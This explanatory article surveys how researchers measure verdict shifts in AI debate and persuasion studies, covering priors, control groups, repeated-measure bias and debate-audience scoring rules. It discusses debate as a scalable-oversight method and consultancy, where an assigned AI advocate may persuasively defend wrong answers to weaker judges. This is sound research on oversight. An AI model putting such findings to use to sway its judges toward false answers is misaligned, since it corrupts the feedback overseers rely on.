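# Verdict shift from judges' unaided priors as an effect measure in debate and persuasion studies

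## What is a verdict shift, and where does the unaided prior come from?

A verdict shift is the difference between a judge's verdict after hearing arguments and the verdict that the same judge, or a comparable one, gives without them. The verdict without arguments is the unaided prior. The judge may be a language model or a person, including a survey respondent who rates a policy or a moral case. Researchers use the shift to measure the effects of debates between AI systems and of AI attempts to change people's opinions.

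*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. A participant reads two statements about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. One is that the United States banned such flights, constraining an existing market. The other is that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that the idea was not viable. The participant picks the statement that seems correct and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, then debate in writing, each defending one statement over three rounds with a limit of 100 words a turn. Afterward, the participant picks again and gives a new confidence. Someone who chose the research statement at 60 and later chose the ban at 70 has changed sides. Someone who chose the research statement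 both times, at 60 and then at 45, has also shifted, but a count of changed answers would not include that shift.

Researchers can combine several judges' verdict shifts in more than one way. In the example below, ten invented judges answer the supersonic question before and after a debate.

| Judge | Before | After | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban | Ban | No |
| B | Ban | Ban | No |
| C | Ban | Ban | No |
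| D | Ban | Research | Yes |
| E | Research | Ban | Yes |
| F | Research | Ban | Yes |
| G | Research | Ban | Yes |
| H | Research | Research | No |
| I | Research | Research | No |
| J | Research | Research | No |

Four of the ten judges chose the ban before the debate and six chose it afterwards, a net change of two judges, or 20 percentage points, toward the ban. The flip rate, the share of judges whose verdict changed in either direction, is 40%, because D switched away from the ban while E, F and G switched to it. The same net change can occur with very different flip rates. If only E and F had switched to the ban and nobody had switched away, the flip rate would be 20%. If all ten judges had switched, six toward the ban and four away from it, the flip rate would be 100%.

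### Debate, consultancy and the answer key

In this literature, a debate is a protocol in which two advocates argue for opposite answers before a judge. AI researchers study it because developers train their systems partly on human feedback. This feedback has to stay accurate even when the systems know more than the people who give it, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. Two equally strong systems would expose the flaws in each other's arguments so that a weaker judge could pick the better answer.

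In a consultancy, one advocate argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, to a judge who can question the advocate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) devised it as a comparison for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their consultant had a 50% chance of defending the correct answer and could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that judges in both protocols received the same amount of argument per round. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones end up rewarding whatever sounds true.

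An answer key is an independent record of which verdict is correct, and its quality varies between experiments. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories that every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered correctly. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements from sources such as NASA, and no domain experts verified the statements.

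Some questions, including many about policy and morality, have no answer key. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose appeal cases in which at least one judge dissented, taking the dissent as a sign that competent lawyers disagree about the answer.

### Three sources of the unaided prior

In the supersonic experiment, the prior is the judge's own earlier answer. Rahman and colleagues also used judges' earlier answers, collecting a true-or-false verdict and a confidence rating, and Michael and colleagues had judges state probabilities before the debaters' opening statements. Both answers come from the same person, with the same general knowledge, politics and habits in using a 0–100 scale. Because each judge gives both verdicts, researchers can also count flips in each direction. Carro and colleagues chose this design partly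 to see how often a debate corrected a mistaken judge and how often it misled a correct one.

Other things change between the two answers. Time passes, the judge sees the question a second time, and extreme first answers tend to move back toward the middle even without any influence (regression to the mean). The judge has also committed to a position. The effect of that commitment is hard to isolate in people, because they can't be made to forget their first answer.

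This is possible with a language model. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked the model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and asked again. The model changed its mind in 13.1% of cases when the second prompt showed its first answer, and in 32.5% when they replaced that answer with "xx". The kinds of advice were the same in both conditions, so the visible answer alone accounts for the gap. Psychologists have found a related tendency in human choices. Asking judges for a prior may therefore reduce the later shift, though the size of the effect in a language model can't be used to estimate its size in people.

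A separate group of judges who see no arguments can supply the prior instead. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation. But the effect was the average final rating of people an AI had tried to persuade minus the average final rating of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. News events and being asked the same question twice affect both groups, so their effects largely cancel out.

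This comparison gives only an average and can't show which judges changed their verdicts. If the "Before" column in the table came from ten other people, we could still compare four with six, but we couldn't calculate a flip rate, because no judge would have given two verdicts. With groups as small as ten, the difference could also be due to chance in who ended up in which group.

When the judge is a language model, the unaided prior can also come from a fresh copy of the same model that answers without the transcript. Kenton and colleagues give the judge model only the question and two possible answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) calls a judge in this position "naive" and uses it partly to check whether the model already knows the answers from its training. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*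 (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the comparison as a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is the question, y is the model's answer, c is the text that has accumulated in front of the model, and ∅ means no such text. The shift is the change in each answer's probability when c replaces ∅.

A fresh copy has the same training as the copy that reads the debate and no memory of an earlier answer, so comparing the two comes closer than any human comparison to observing the same judge in two conditions at once. Their answers can still differ because models usually pick their words partly at random and because small differences in a prompt's wording can tip a close decision. Kumaran and colleagues measured this instability with a condition that hid the first answer and left the advice blank, so any change of mind had to come from random sampling or the altered prompt. A researcher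 can reduce the random variation by asking many fresh copies and comparing proportions, but this doesn't reduce the effect of wording.

The comparison also does not identify which part of the added text caused the shift. Geng and colleagues asked models survey questions before and after they read long documents on political topics, with no advocate involved. One model, Grok 4, changed 27.2% of its stated positions.

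Suttle and Lillis object to using a verdict reached without arguments as a baseline, at least for courts. Fairness requires a judge to hear both parties and be open to persuasion by either, so a verdict reached before hearing them has no special standing as a baseline. They think a judge who never changes position is a bad judge, and so is one who always follows the better advocate. They compare verdicts across advocates of different skill instead of using an unaided prior. Their objection matters less when the aim is only to describe how far a judge moved, and much more when someone treats the unaided verdict as the judge's "real" opinion and the movement as a distortion of it.

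### Unaided judges are not uninformed

An "unaided" judge has not yet heard the experiment's arguments, but still has years of exposure to news, conversation and schooling. Druckman and Leeper (2012), in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, call such earlier exposure "pretreatment" and complain that nearly all experiments on political communication neglect it. If a respondent has already heard the main arguments about a tax, hearing them again may produce only a small shift, which would be a poor measure of their original effect.

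How much judges already know or believe about the question differs greatly between experiments. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges faced questions about fictional stories they had not read, and their priors lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so they were close to uninformed as well as unaided. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues screened 650 candidates to find 68 judges who already had views on COVID-19, half mainstream and half skeptical.

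A group average near 50% can hide this difference, because individual judges may be fairly sure of themselves in opposite directions. In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges picked the correct statement 48.49% of the time before any debate, which is close to chance. But the researchers had arranged for roughly half of the judges to hold a correct belief about the broader topic (for example, that supersonic aircraft exist) and half to hold a mistaken one.

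A language model's prior comes from its training data. In the same study, models with no assigned beliefs were right 79.58% of the time before the debate, and Carro and colleagues think the relevant facts were probably in the training data. They also instructed some models to hold a true or a false belief about the topic, so the experimenters partly created those models' priors. They told these models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so a later shift may reflect how the model balanced the two instructions.

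Judges can also have beliefs about whoever is arguing. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) doubt that evaluators of AI systems will ever have no expectations, since a person hired to check a system will tend to assume it is competent. Participants in their experiments knew that the model was usually but not always right. A judge who expects this may have no opinion about the question and still be inclined to accept the model's answer.

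An unaided prior also differs from the verdict of a judge who has read a neutral briefing. A briefing contains no advocacy, but its information can change a judge's verdict substantially. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, model judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 48% of the time, while a model judge with the full story reached 92.5%. In Kenton and colleagues' reading tasks, judges who saw a debate were more accurate than judges without the article, but not more accurate than judges with it. A shift measured from the unaided prior therefore combines the effect of new facts with the effect of having advocates present them. Measuring from a briefed judge's verdict comes closer to isolating the advocates' effect.

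### Three claims that one number has to support

Suppose a researcher reports that the ten judges shifted 20 points toward the ban. Readers may take that figure as evidence that the judges' views changed, that the arguments caused the change, or that the judges now judge better.

The two columns of verdicts show that the judges moved, once the researcher has said which kind of movement the figure counts. To conclude that the arguments moved them, the researcher also needs a view of what would have happened without the arguments. Some of the four judges who changed sides may have been guessing both times, and a person who guesses at random between two answers will change answers half the time.

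Showing that the judges improved requires an answer key. In Carro and colleagues' key, the ban is the correct answer, so accuracy among the ten judges rose from 40% to 60%, with three beneficial flips (wrong to right) and one harmful flip (right to wrong). If the research statement had been the correct answer, the same ten pairs of verdicts would have meant a fall from 60% to 40%, while the net movement toward the ban and the flip rate would have stayed the same. Carro and colleagues chose questions with verifiable answers because, they argue, a debate on a subjective question might shift judges' beliefs without improving their judgment, and the resulting verdicts would not necessarily be better feedback for training an honest model.

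Even with an answer key, "better" can mean more than one thing. A judge may get the supersonic question right after the debate without having learned anything that carries over to the next question. After the debate about the ban, Carro and colleagues tested for this by asking some judges a different question on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

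The following sections cover the three claims in this order, starting with when a researcher can attribute a shift to the arguments.

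## When can a shift be credited to the arguments?

In a pre-post design, the prior is the judge's own earlier answer. Without a control group, the resulting shift can include more than the effect of the arguments. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, provide a notation for experiments that measure the same person twice. Applied to this design, it gives:

second answer − first answer = τ + (π₂ − π₁) + δ

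Here τ is the effect of the arguments on this judge. The terms π₁ and π₂ are the answers the judge would have given on the two occasions with no arguments and no earlier question, and δ is whatever carries over from the first answer to the second. A researcher who reports the average difference as the effect of the debate assumes that the other terms average to zero.

### Random variation and regression to the mean

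People often answer the same question differently on different days. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How stable are moral judgments*, asked participants whether people in sacrificial dilemmas (in which harming someone would save others) should act, and asked again six to eight days later. On average, 49% of the ratings changed. In 14% of cases, participants made a judgment in one wave but not the other. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. If a debate had taken place during that week, researchers using a pre-post design without a control group would have attributed all of this change to the debate.

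Random variation affects the absolute shift and the flip rate much more than the average signed shift. With enough judges, random upward and downward changes tend to cancel out in the signed average, but the other two measures count changes in either direction. For example, if ratings on a 0–10 scale have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two occasions, and the changes follow a bell curve, the average judge moves about one point up or down without any influence. With a correlation of 0.66, the average movement is 1.3 points.

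We can also predict the direction of the random change from a judge's first answer if every answer is a stable opinion plus a random error, and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated and equally large on average. A judge who answers 8 when the group's mean is 5 probably has a higher opinion than most, and probably also had an error that pushed the answer up. Because only the opinion carries over to the second occasion, the second answer will probably be lower.

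The correlation r shows how much of the gap will remain. Because the errors are unrelated, the covariance between the two answers equals the variance of the stable opinions. Dividing it by the total variance of the answers gives r, which is therefore the share of the variation that comes from stable opinions. It is also the slope of the line that best predicts the second answer from the first:

expected second answer = mean + r × (first answer − mean)

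If the mean is 5 and r is 0.8, a judge who first answers 8 has an expected second answer of 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4. On average, these judges move 0.6 points toward the mean without hearing an argument. With the correlation of 0.66 from the moral dilemmas, they would move about one point. Judges who start at 2 move up by the same amounts.

These movements cancel across an unselected sample, so regression to the mean does not distort the average signed shift. It does bias the results when researchers recruit only people with strong opinions, or when an AI system argues against whatever the judge said first. In the second case, judges who started at 8 hear arguments for a lower rating and judges who started at 2 hear arguments for a higher one. Both groups then move 0.6 points toward the advocate's side even if the arguments have no effect. The same pattern can make a debate appear to moderate extreme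 judges.

Verdicts tend to regress toward the mean of the population the judges come from, which may be far from the midpoint of the scale. A vaccine skeptic's verdict will tend to regress toward the average of their own community, even if that community is mostly skeptical.

### Longer thought, guesses about the purpose, and consistency

A debate makes judges spend several minutes thinking about a question, and thinking can change a rating by itself, which is known as the "mere thought" effect. Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, had 64 students rate fictitious people, each described by four or eight adjectives, on a scale from −7 (strong dislike) to +7 (strong liking). The researchers then showed each student again some descriptions that the student had rated 3 or 4 points from neutral. The student either thought about the person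 for 90 seconds or filled in an unrelated questionnaire, then gave a new rating. After thought, 52% of the ratings were more extreme than before, compared with 39% after distraction.

Nearly all of this difference came from the four-adjective descriptions. For those, ratings moved away from neutral by an average of 0.53 points after thought and toward neutral by 0.34 points after distraction. Regression to the mean would produce the movement toward neutral, since the researchers had selected fairly strong ratings. Tesser and Cowan attribute the movement away from neutral to people imagining further traits that fit their first impression, which is easier when they know little about the person. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, explored another explanation based on how people regard their own thoughts.

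The effect may be modest. *Cognitive complexity and the affects of thought on attitude change* reports results that contradict Tesser's explanation and suggest the effect is limited in generality and strength. In *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification*, a dissertation on attitudes to alcohol and food, Min (2005) found that mere thought made attitudes slightly more extreme, while analyzing reasons made them slightly less so. Since judges in a debate have to weigh reasons, the extra thinking could make their views more or less extreme. Even repeating the question might matter, because Brauer and colleagues (1995) cite studies in which repeated exposure to something made attitudes toward it more extreme without any new information.

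Judges may also guess what the experimenter wants. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, give several reasons why repeating a question right after an argument could exaggerate the shift. Some people find disagreement unpleasant and treat the repeated question as an invitation to agree. Others may assume that no survey would ask for the same information twice, so the question must now be about the argument. McDonald and Hanmer acknowledge little evidence that people in survey experiments change their answers to please the researcher, but they think a survey that supplies new information and then repeats the question makes its purpose unusually obvious.

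The wish to look consistent has the opposite effect. Someone who has just stated an opinion may resist an argument against it, or interpret the argument in a way that leaves the opinion intact, because changing their mind would suggest that their first answer was wrong. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 when its first answer was visible. We can't predict from theory whether the pressure to agree or the pressure to be consistent is stronger.

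### What different control groups remove

In each of the designs below, researchers assign judges at random to hear the arguments or not. Without random assignment, the two groups might have differed from the start. The comparison also fails if judges who dislike the arguments drop out, since the remaining judges no longer match the control group.

| Control | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
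| No-argument control, with one answer from each judge | Outside events, regression to the mean, effects of answering twice | Effects of holding a conversation, extra thought about the question, guesses about the purpose |
| Control conversation on an unrelated topic, with one answer from each judge | All of the above, plus general effects of conversation such as tiredness or mood | Extra thought about the question, guesses prompted by the arguments |
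| Pre-post design with a no-argument control | Outside events, regression to the mean, effects of answering twice that are the same in both groups | Effects of conversation and extra thought, and any effect of the first answer on how judges respond to the arguments |

An unrelated conversation is an especially useful control when the advocate is a chatbot, because some people may answer differently after any pleasant or tiring exchange with one. DeliberationBench, a benchmark of AI influence on people's opinions, uses a chat about travel as this control. Researchers can also combine the last two rows by asking everyone beforehand and giving the control group an unrelated conversation.

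None of these controls separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of the time judges spend thinking about the question. Separating them requires another group that thinks about the same question for the same length of time without hearing an advocate. A study that measures the total effect of sitting through a debate does not need this group, because the extra thought is part of that effect.

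In a pre-post design with a control group, the estimated effect is the average change among judges who heard the arguments minus the average change among those who did not. Suppose all the judges in both groups first answered 8. Those who hear arguments against their position end at 6.6 on average, and the control group ends at 7.4. The raw shift is 1.4 points, but 0.6 would have happened anyway, so the arguments account for 0.8.

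The first answers also make the estimate more precise. People's opinions vary widely before the experiment, which makes a small effect hard to detect from final answers alone. Adjusting for first answers multiplies the standard error by about √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between first and final answers. This factor is 0.6 when r is 0.8. However, asking first may change how judges respond to the arguments. The δ defined above may then differ between the two groups, and subtracting one group's change from the other's will not remove it.

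### The Solomon four-group design

The Solomon four-group design tests whether asking judges for their view before they hear the arguments changes the arguments' effect. Researchers randomly assign judges to four groups that cover every combination of being asked first or not and hearing the arguments or not.

| Group | Answers beforehand? | Hears arguments? | Average final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
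| 1 | Yes | Yes | 6.2 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 5.0 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 6.5 |
| 4 | No | No | 5.0 |

The arguments raised the final rating by 1.2 points among judges who answered beforehand (group 1 minus group 2) and by 1.5 points among those who didn't (group 3 minus group 4). Asking first therefore reduced the arguments' effect by 0.3 points, or 20%. Groups 2 and 4 ended at the same rating, so asking first had no effect on judges who were given no arguments.

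The design requires a very large number of judges. With the same number of judges, the gap between two effects has twice the standard error of a single effect estimated from the whole sample. If the gap is also only a fifth as large as the effect, detecting it takes ten times the precision, and so about 100 times as many judges. This figure doesn't account for the precision that first answers add. A small experiment that finds no difference between asking first and not asking is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

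Researchers can apply the same idea to background questions. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, discuss an experiment in Kenya on how voters respond when a candidate talks about land rights. Asking voters how secure their land is before the speech could bring the issue to mind and weaken the speech's effect, while asking afterwards could let the speech influence the answer. The experimenters randomized whether the question came before or after the speech. In a debate study, a question about politics or religion before the arguments could cause the same priming problem, even if the researcher never asks for a prior verdict.

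### Experiments on asking first

For years, most political scientists asked about the outcome only after the treatment, partly because they feared that asking beforehand would distort the result. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared designs with one measurement and designs with two in six studies. The designs tended to give the same results, but those with two measurements were much more precise. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a study needed about 1,000 respondents with one measurement and about 200 to 600 with two. Clifford and colleagues encouraged researchers to adopt repeated measurement, and many did.

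Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran a much larger test with 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Every respondent took part in six classic experiments. The researchers measured the outcome once in two of these, chosen at random for each person, and twice in the other four.

Three of the six used a pre-post design with a comparison group. In one, respondents gave their opinion on foreign aid, some then learned that it makes up about 1% of the federal budget, and everyone answered again. The other three used a within-subject design, in which each person answered two versions of a question in random order. For example, respondents rated spending on "welfare" and spending on "assistance to the poor".

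Measuring twice reduced the estimated effects by 20% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. In one panel, the foreign aid information raised support by 0.111 on a 0-to-1 scale when people answered once, and by 0.068 when they answered twice. Sixteen of the 18 comparisons (six experiments in three panels) showed a reduction. Both exceptions came from an experiment about the location of an opioid clinic. The average reduction was 21% in the pre-post experiments and 15% in the within-subject experiments, though the 15% reduction was not statistically significant.

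Clifford and colleagues' studies were probably too small to detect a reduction of this size. Jordan and colleagues still recommend measuring twice in most research, because doing so roughly halved the standard error. A later version of their paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends it for "many" applications.

We can use these averages to estimate when measuring twice is worthwhile. If it shrinks the effect by a fifth and halves the standard error, it typically has a smaller error than measuring once, as long as the one-measurement estimate would be less than about 4.3 standard errors from zero. Most experiments on small persuasive effects are in that range. In a very large experiment, the bias matters more than the gain in precision.

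Researchers often put the two measurements far apart, hoping respondents will forget their first answer. Jordan and colleagues varied the distance and found that it made very little difference. If anything, effects were slightly smaller when more material separated the questions.

The reduction was much larger among people who correctly reported whether they had changed their answer, which would fit with people wanting to be consistent. But the researchers collected these reports after the treatment, and the treatment affected how accurate the reports were, so they treat the result as only suggestive.

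### Why one study found inflated effects

McDonald and Hanmer found an increase rather than a reduction. They randomly assigned respondents to answer a policy question either once or three times. Those who answered once did so either with no argument or after reading a single argument. Those who answered three times did so before reading any argument, after reading one for or against the policy, and again after reading one for the other side. The researchers compared each of these people's later answers with their first.

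| Argument | Change in support, one answer each | Change in support, repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C., residents pay federal taxes (for statehood) | +5.6 points | +9.5 points |
| D.C. officials have had corruption scandals (against statehood) | −2.2 points | −9.2 points |
| Drug price negotiations could limit access to new drugs (against negotiations) | −23 points | −51 points |

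The statehood study had 1,969 respondents, and neither of its gaps between designs was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.31 and p = 0.07). The drug price study had 2,002, and its gap was clearly significant. The design also affected whether a majority supported the negotiations. After reading about limited access, 72% of people who answered once supported them, compared with 42% of those who answered repeatedly.

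McDonald and Hanmer call their design "repeated measures within-subjects," but it differs from both designs that Jordan and colleagues tested. In Jordan and colleagues' pre-post experiments, a randomly assigned comparison group also answered twice, so any general effect of repetition canceled out when the groups were compared. In their within-subject experiments, people compared two wordings, with half randomly assigned to see each wording first. McDonald and Hanmer's repeated group always answered first without an argument, and no comparison group answered repeatedly without arguments.

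The missing comparison group is probably only part of the explanation. Support for drug price negotiations barely changed after respondents in the repeated group read that the policy could save people money, so answering again did not by itself make support collapse. The order of the two arguments also made no detectable difference. This suggests that many people who first read about limited access withdrew their support, then restored it one question later after reading about savings. They may have been rating the latest argument instead of the policy, as McDonald and Hanmer suspected. A control group that answered repeatedly without reading arguments would not have removed this kind of inflation.

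McDonald and Hanmer also note that they did not space out the questions. Spacing mattered little in Jordan and colleagues' experiments, but their respondents did not go back and forth between opposing arguments on one issue. No study here varied the comparison group, the spacing and the number of arguments separately, so the exact cause is uncertain.

A debate study that has a control group and asks judges for one prior and one final verdict resembles the pre-post experiments, and may understate the effect somewhat. A study that asks for a new verdict after every speech and compares each with the judge's first answer is closer to McDonald and Hanmer's design, and may overstate the effect.

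### When the same judge sees both conditions

Some researchers put each judge through two conditions, with half the judges taking them in the opposite order. Averaging over both orders gives a precise estimate, but the first condition can affect a judge's answer in the second. Liu and Zhang show that the average is still correct if this carryover is the same in both orders. Otherwise, the estimate is off by half the difference. For example, if the true effect is 1 point and the average carryover is 0.4 points higher in the group that receives the treatment second, the estimate will be 1.2 points.

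Researchers commonly test for unequal carryover and use the combined estimate if the test finds none. Liu and Zhang use Clifford and colleagues' data on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" to show that this test can miss unequal carryover. They subtracted 0.20 points, on a three-point scale, from one group's second answers, and the test still failed to detect a difference. They recommend arguing from the subject matter that carryover should be equal, and reporting how large a difference would overturn the conclusion. In the published studies they checked this way, many conclusions held under plausible differences in carryover.

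A shift is hard to credit to the arguments when the same judge answers the same question with and without a debate, because a judge who reads the debate first can't then give an unaided verdict. Using different but comparable questions in the two conditions reduces the problem, though a judge may still learn from a debate on one question how to approach the next.

### Asking judges whether they changed their minds

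A researcher without judges' priors might ask them at the end whether the arguments changed their minds. Pollsters often ask such questions. In 2017, a polling firm asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent said "more likely," and commentators expressed outrage at these voters.

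Graham and Coppock (2020), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that many of these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway. They call this response substitution, in which people use a question about change to express their overall opinion. It exaggerates reported change because someone whose strong opinion has not changed may still choose "more likely" or "less likely". In their experiments, letting people state their overall opinion first reduced the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points.

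They also compared self-reports with the results of randomized experiments. One concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator accused of sexual harassment. When Graham and Coppock asked directly, 87% of Democrats said that the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish, while 57% of Republicans said that it made no difference. In the experiment, reading about the accusation had almost no effect on Democrats' support (0.02 points on a seven-point scale) but reduced Republicans' support by 2.01 points. Democrats had little support to withdraw from a Republican candidate. Across ten such experiments, each analyzed separately for Democrats and Republicans, the self-reports pointed in the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons.

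People can also fail to notice real changes. Jordan and colleagues asked respondents in their pre-post experiments whether their views had changed since earlier in the survey. Among those whose answers had changed, half said their views had stayed about the same, and 11% reported a change in the direction opposite to the actual one. Among those who had given the same answer twice, 19% reported a change, although some of them may have moved too little for the scale to register.

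Graham and Coppock propose asking people for their current opinion and then what they would have answered without the information. For a debate, the judge would give a final verdict and then estimate the verdict they would have given without hearing it. In 20 comparisons with experimental results, this format gave the wrong direction in only 3, and in those cases neither the estimate nor the experimental result differed clearly from zero. But its estimates differed significantly from the experimental results in 6 of the 20. Graham and Coppock therefore treat the answers as people's beliefs about what influenced them, which can be wrong.

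## How does the scoring rule change who seems to have moved the judges?

A control group can show that a debate moved its judges. Deciding which advocate moved them more also requires a scoring rule, and different rules can produce different winners from the same votes. Public debates where the audience votes before and after provide many examples.

In Intelligence Squared U.S., a long-running American series later renamed Open to Debate, two teams argue for and against a motion. Audience members vote "for," "against" or "undecided" before and after the debate. The moderator, John Donvan, told Slate (2015) that victory goes to the side "whose numbers have changed the most" in percentage points. More exactly, the organizers subtract each side's first percentage from its second, and the side with the larger result wins. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance," the "for"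 side gained 20 points and the "against" side gained 5, while the undecided share fell by 25.

In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied 108 of these debates. "For" won 52, "against" won 53 and three were ties, so the rule does not generally favor either side of a motion. In 30% of the debates, the two sides' gains differed by fewer than 10 points. The researchers also counted laughter and applause to check that the votes reflected what happened on stage. Both teams drew similar reactions to their opening statements, but the eventual winners drew more laughter during the discussion and more applause at the end. The votes therefore seem to partly reflect the debaters' performance, although a weak argument can also draw laughter.

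### Equal persuasion, unequal gains

A side's gain also depends on how many people don't already support it. Suppose that in an audience of 100, 20 people start out for a motion, 50 against it and 30 undecided. The undecided split evenly, and each side loses a tenth of its original supporters to the other. The side for the motion then gains 18 supporters, while the side against it gains 12.

| First vote | People | "For" afterward | "Against" afterward |
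|---|---|---|---|
| For | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Against | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Undecided | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 38 | 62 |

"For" wins because it gains 18 points and the other side gains 12, though both sides persuaded at equal rates. The difference comes from the people who switched sides. "For" won over a tenth of its opponents' 50 supporters, which is five people, and lost a tenth of its own 20, which is two. In general, if the undecided split evenly and each side loses the same fraction s of its supporters to the other, the side that started with fewer supporters wins by 2s times the initial gap between the sides. Here that is 2 × 0.1 × 30, or 6 points.

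Similar cases occur in real debates. Since 2012, Intelligence Squared has published how many people moved between each pair of answers, and Dylan O'Connell used these records to analyze 88 debates in *Winning a Debate*. He tried a rule under which a side wins only if it converts a larger share of its opponents and a larger share of the undecided than the other side does. This rule reversed the result in six debates.

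One of the six was a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous. It began with 57% for, 25% against and 18% undecided. The "for" side converted 44% of its opponents and 39% of the undecided, while the "against" side converted 26% and 33%. The "for" side still ended a point lower than it started, and the "against" side won with a gain of 10 points.

### The advantage of starting behind

The economist Robin Hanson noticed the pattern after debating Bryan Caplan, another economist, whose position started as the audience's favorite but lost support. For *Why Refuse To Debate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compiled the results of 27 Intelligence Squared debates and found that the side with less initial support almost always gained a lot. He guessed that a view seems more plausible to people after they have seen it get half the time in a long, prominent argument. He advised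 anyone whose side is ahead to refuse to debate, if they can do so without having it held against them.

Alex Tabarrok examined the same pattern in Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009). He argued that if the teams are evenly matched on average, an audience that arrives split 30 to 70 should, on average, leave with the same split, with gains in some debates and losses in others. He considered equal switching rates as an explanation, as in the example above, but doubted it because opinion outside debates does not drift toward an even split. For example, people have largely agreed that the moon is not made of cheese. This objection is weaker if Hanson is right, since fringe views rarely get equal time outside a debate hall.

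Tabarrok's best guess was that many "undecided" voters are lying. In one debate, about 30% of the audience claimed to be undecided about whether it is wrong to pay for sex. He doubted that so many people had formed no view in the previous ten years and that most of them then formed one that evening. If these voters' hidden opinions are more evenly divided than the declared ones, their final votes will pull the result toward 50–50 without anyone changing their mind. However, Tabarrok had no direct evidence of lying, and some people may call themselves undecided because they hold a view only weakly.

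Caplan called the voting mechanism "deeply flawed" in Bet On It's *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, even though he had just won a debate under it. He said that a side with no initial support cannot lose, which is true only when there are no undecided voters. If an audience starts with 50% against and 50% undecided, and every undecided voter ends up against, the "for" side loses by 50 points to zero. Caplan also suspected that the rule rewards arguments that sound good at once but are rarely heard, since the first vote already reflects the familiar ones.

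A vote can also change because people reinterpret the motion. Caplan argued for the motion "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere" in 2013 and lost. On Econlib (2013), he suggested that many people first voted for it because they were pro-immigration by ordinary American standards, and that the debate merely convinced them to take the wording literally. He admitted that this story was self-serving and that his only striking evidence was his teammate's views. The possibility still matters for any study with a loosely worded question, because a control group that hears no arguments would not reinterpret the question the same way.

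Larger collections of votes show a weaker pattern than Hanson's. Drutman (2016), in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, examined 119 debates and found that unpopular positions tended to gain and popular ones to lose, most clearly on science and technology. On economics and politics, a popular position was about as likely to gain as an unpopular one. The median shift toward the winner was 15.3 points on science and technology and 7.6 on politics. Part of this difference could arise even if supporters of both positions switched at the same rate, because the position that starts behind then gains more when more people switch.

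In O'Connell's data, the "for" side lost six of the seven debates in which it started with at least 60% support. He found no such trend when the "against" side was the early favorite. Seven debates are too few to show how large the disadvantage is.

### Gaming the first vote

Voters who understand the rule can exploit it by voting against their own side the first time and for it the second. Gene Epstein, who directs the Soho Forum, a debate series with the same kind of vote, describes this method in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*. Each "for" supporter who does this adds one vote to their own side's gain and subtracts one from the other side's, so the margin moves by two votes. In an audience of 400, five such people would create a margin of 2.5 points. A supporter who pretends to be undecided in the first vote moves the margin by one vote.

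In one Soho Forum debate, the "against" side won by 2.43 points after publishing a proposal that its supporters game the vote. Epstein called the result open to question, but noted that few people had read the proposal and that there was no evidence it had affected the outcome. He believes that most people vote sincerely and that insincere votes tend to cancel out because both sides have them. They seem less likely to cancel out when only one side has asked for them. As a precaution, he treats any margin below 5 points as a tie, which applied to 14 of the forum's first 60 debates. The forum also discards the votes of people who vote only once, so latecomers and early leavers cannot create an apparent shift.

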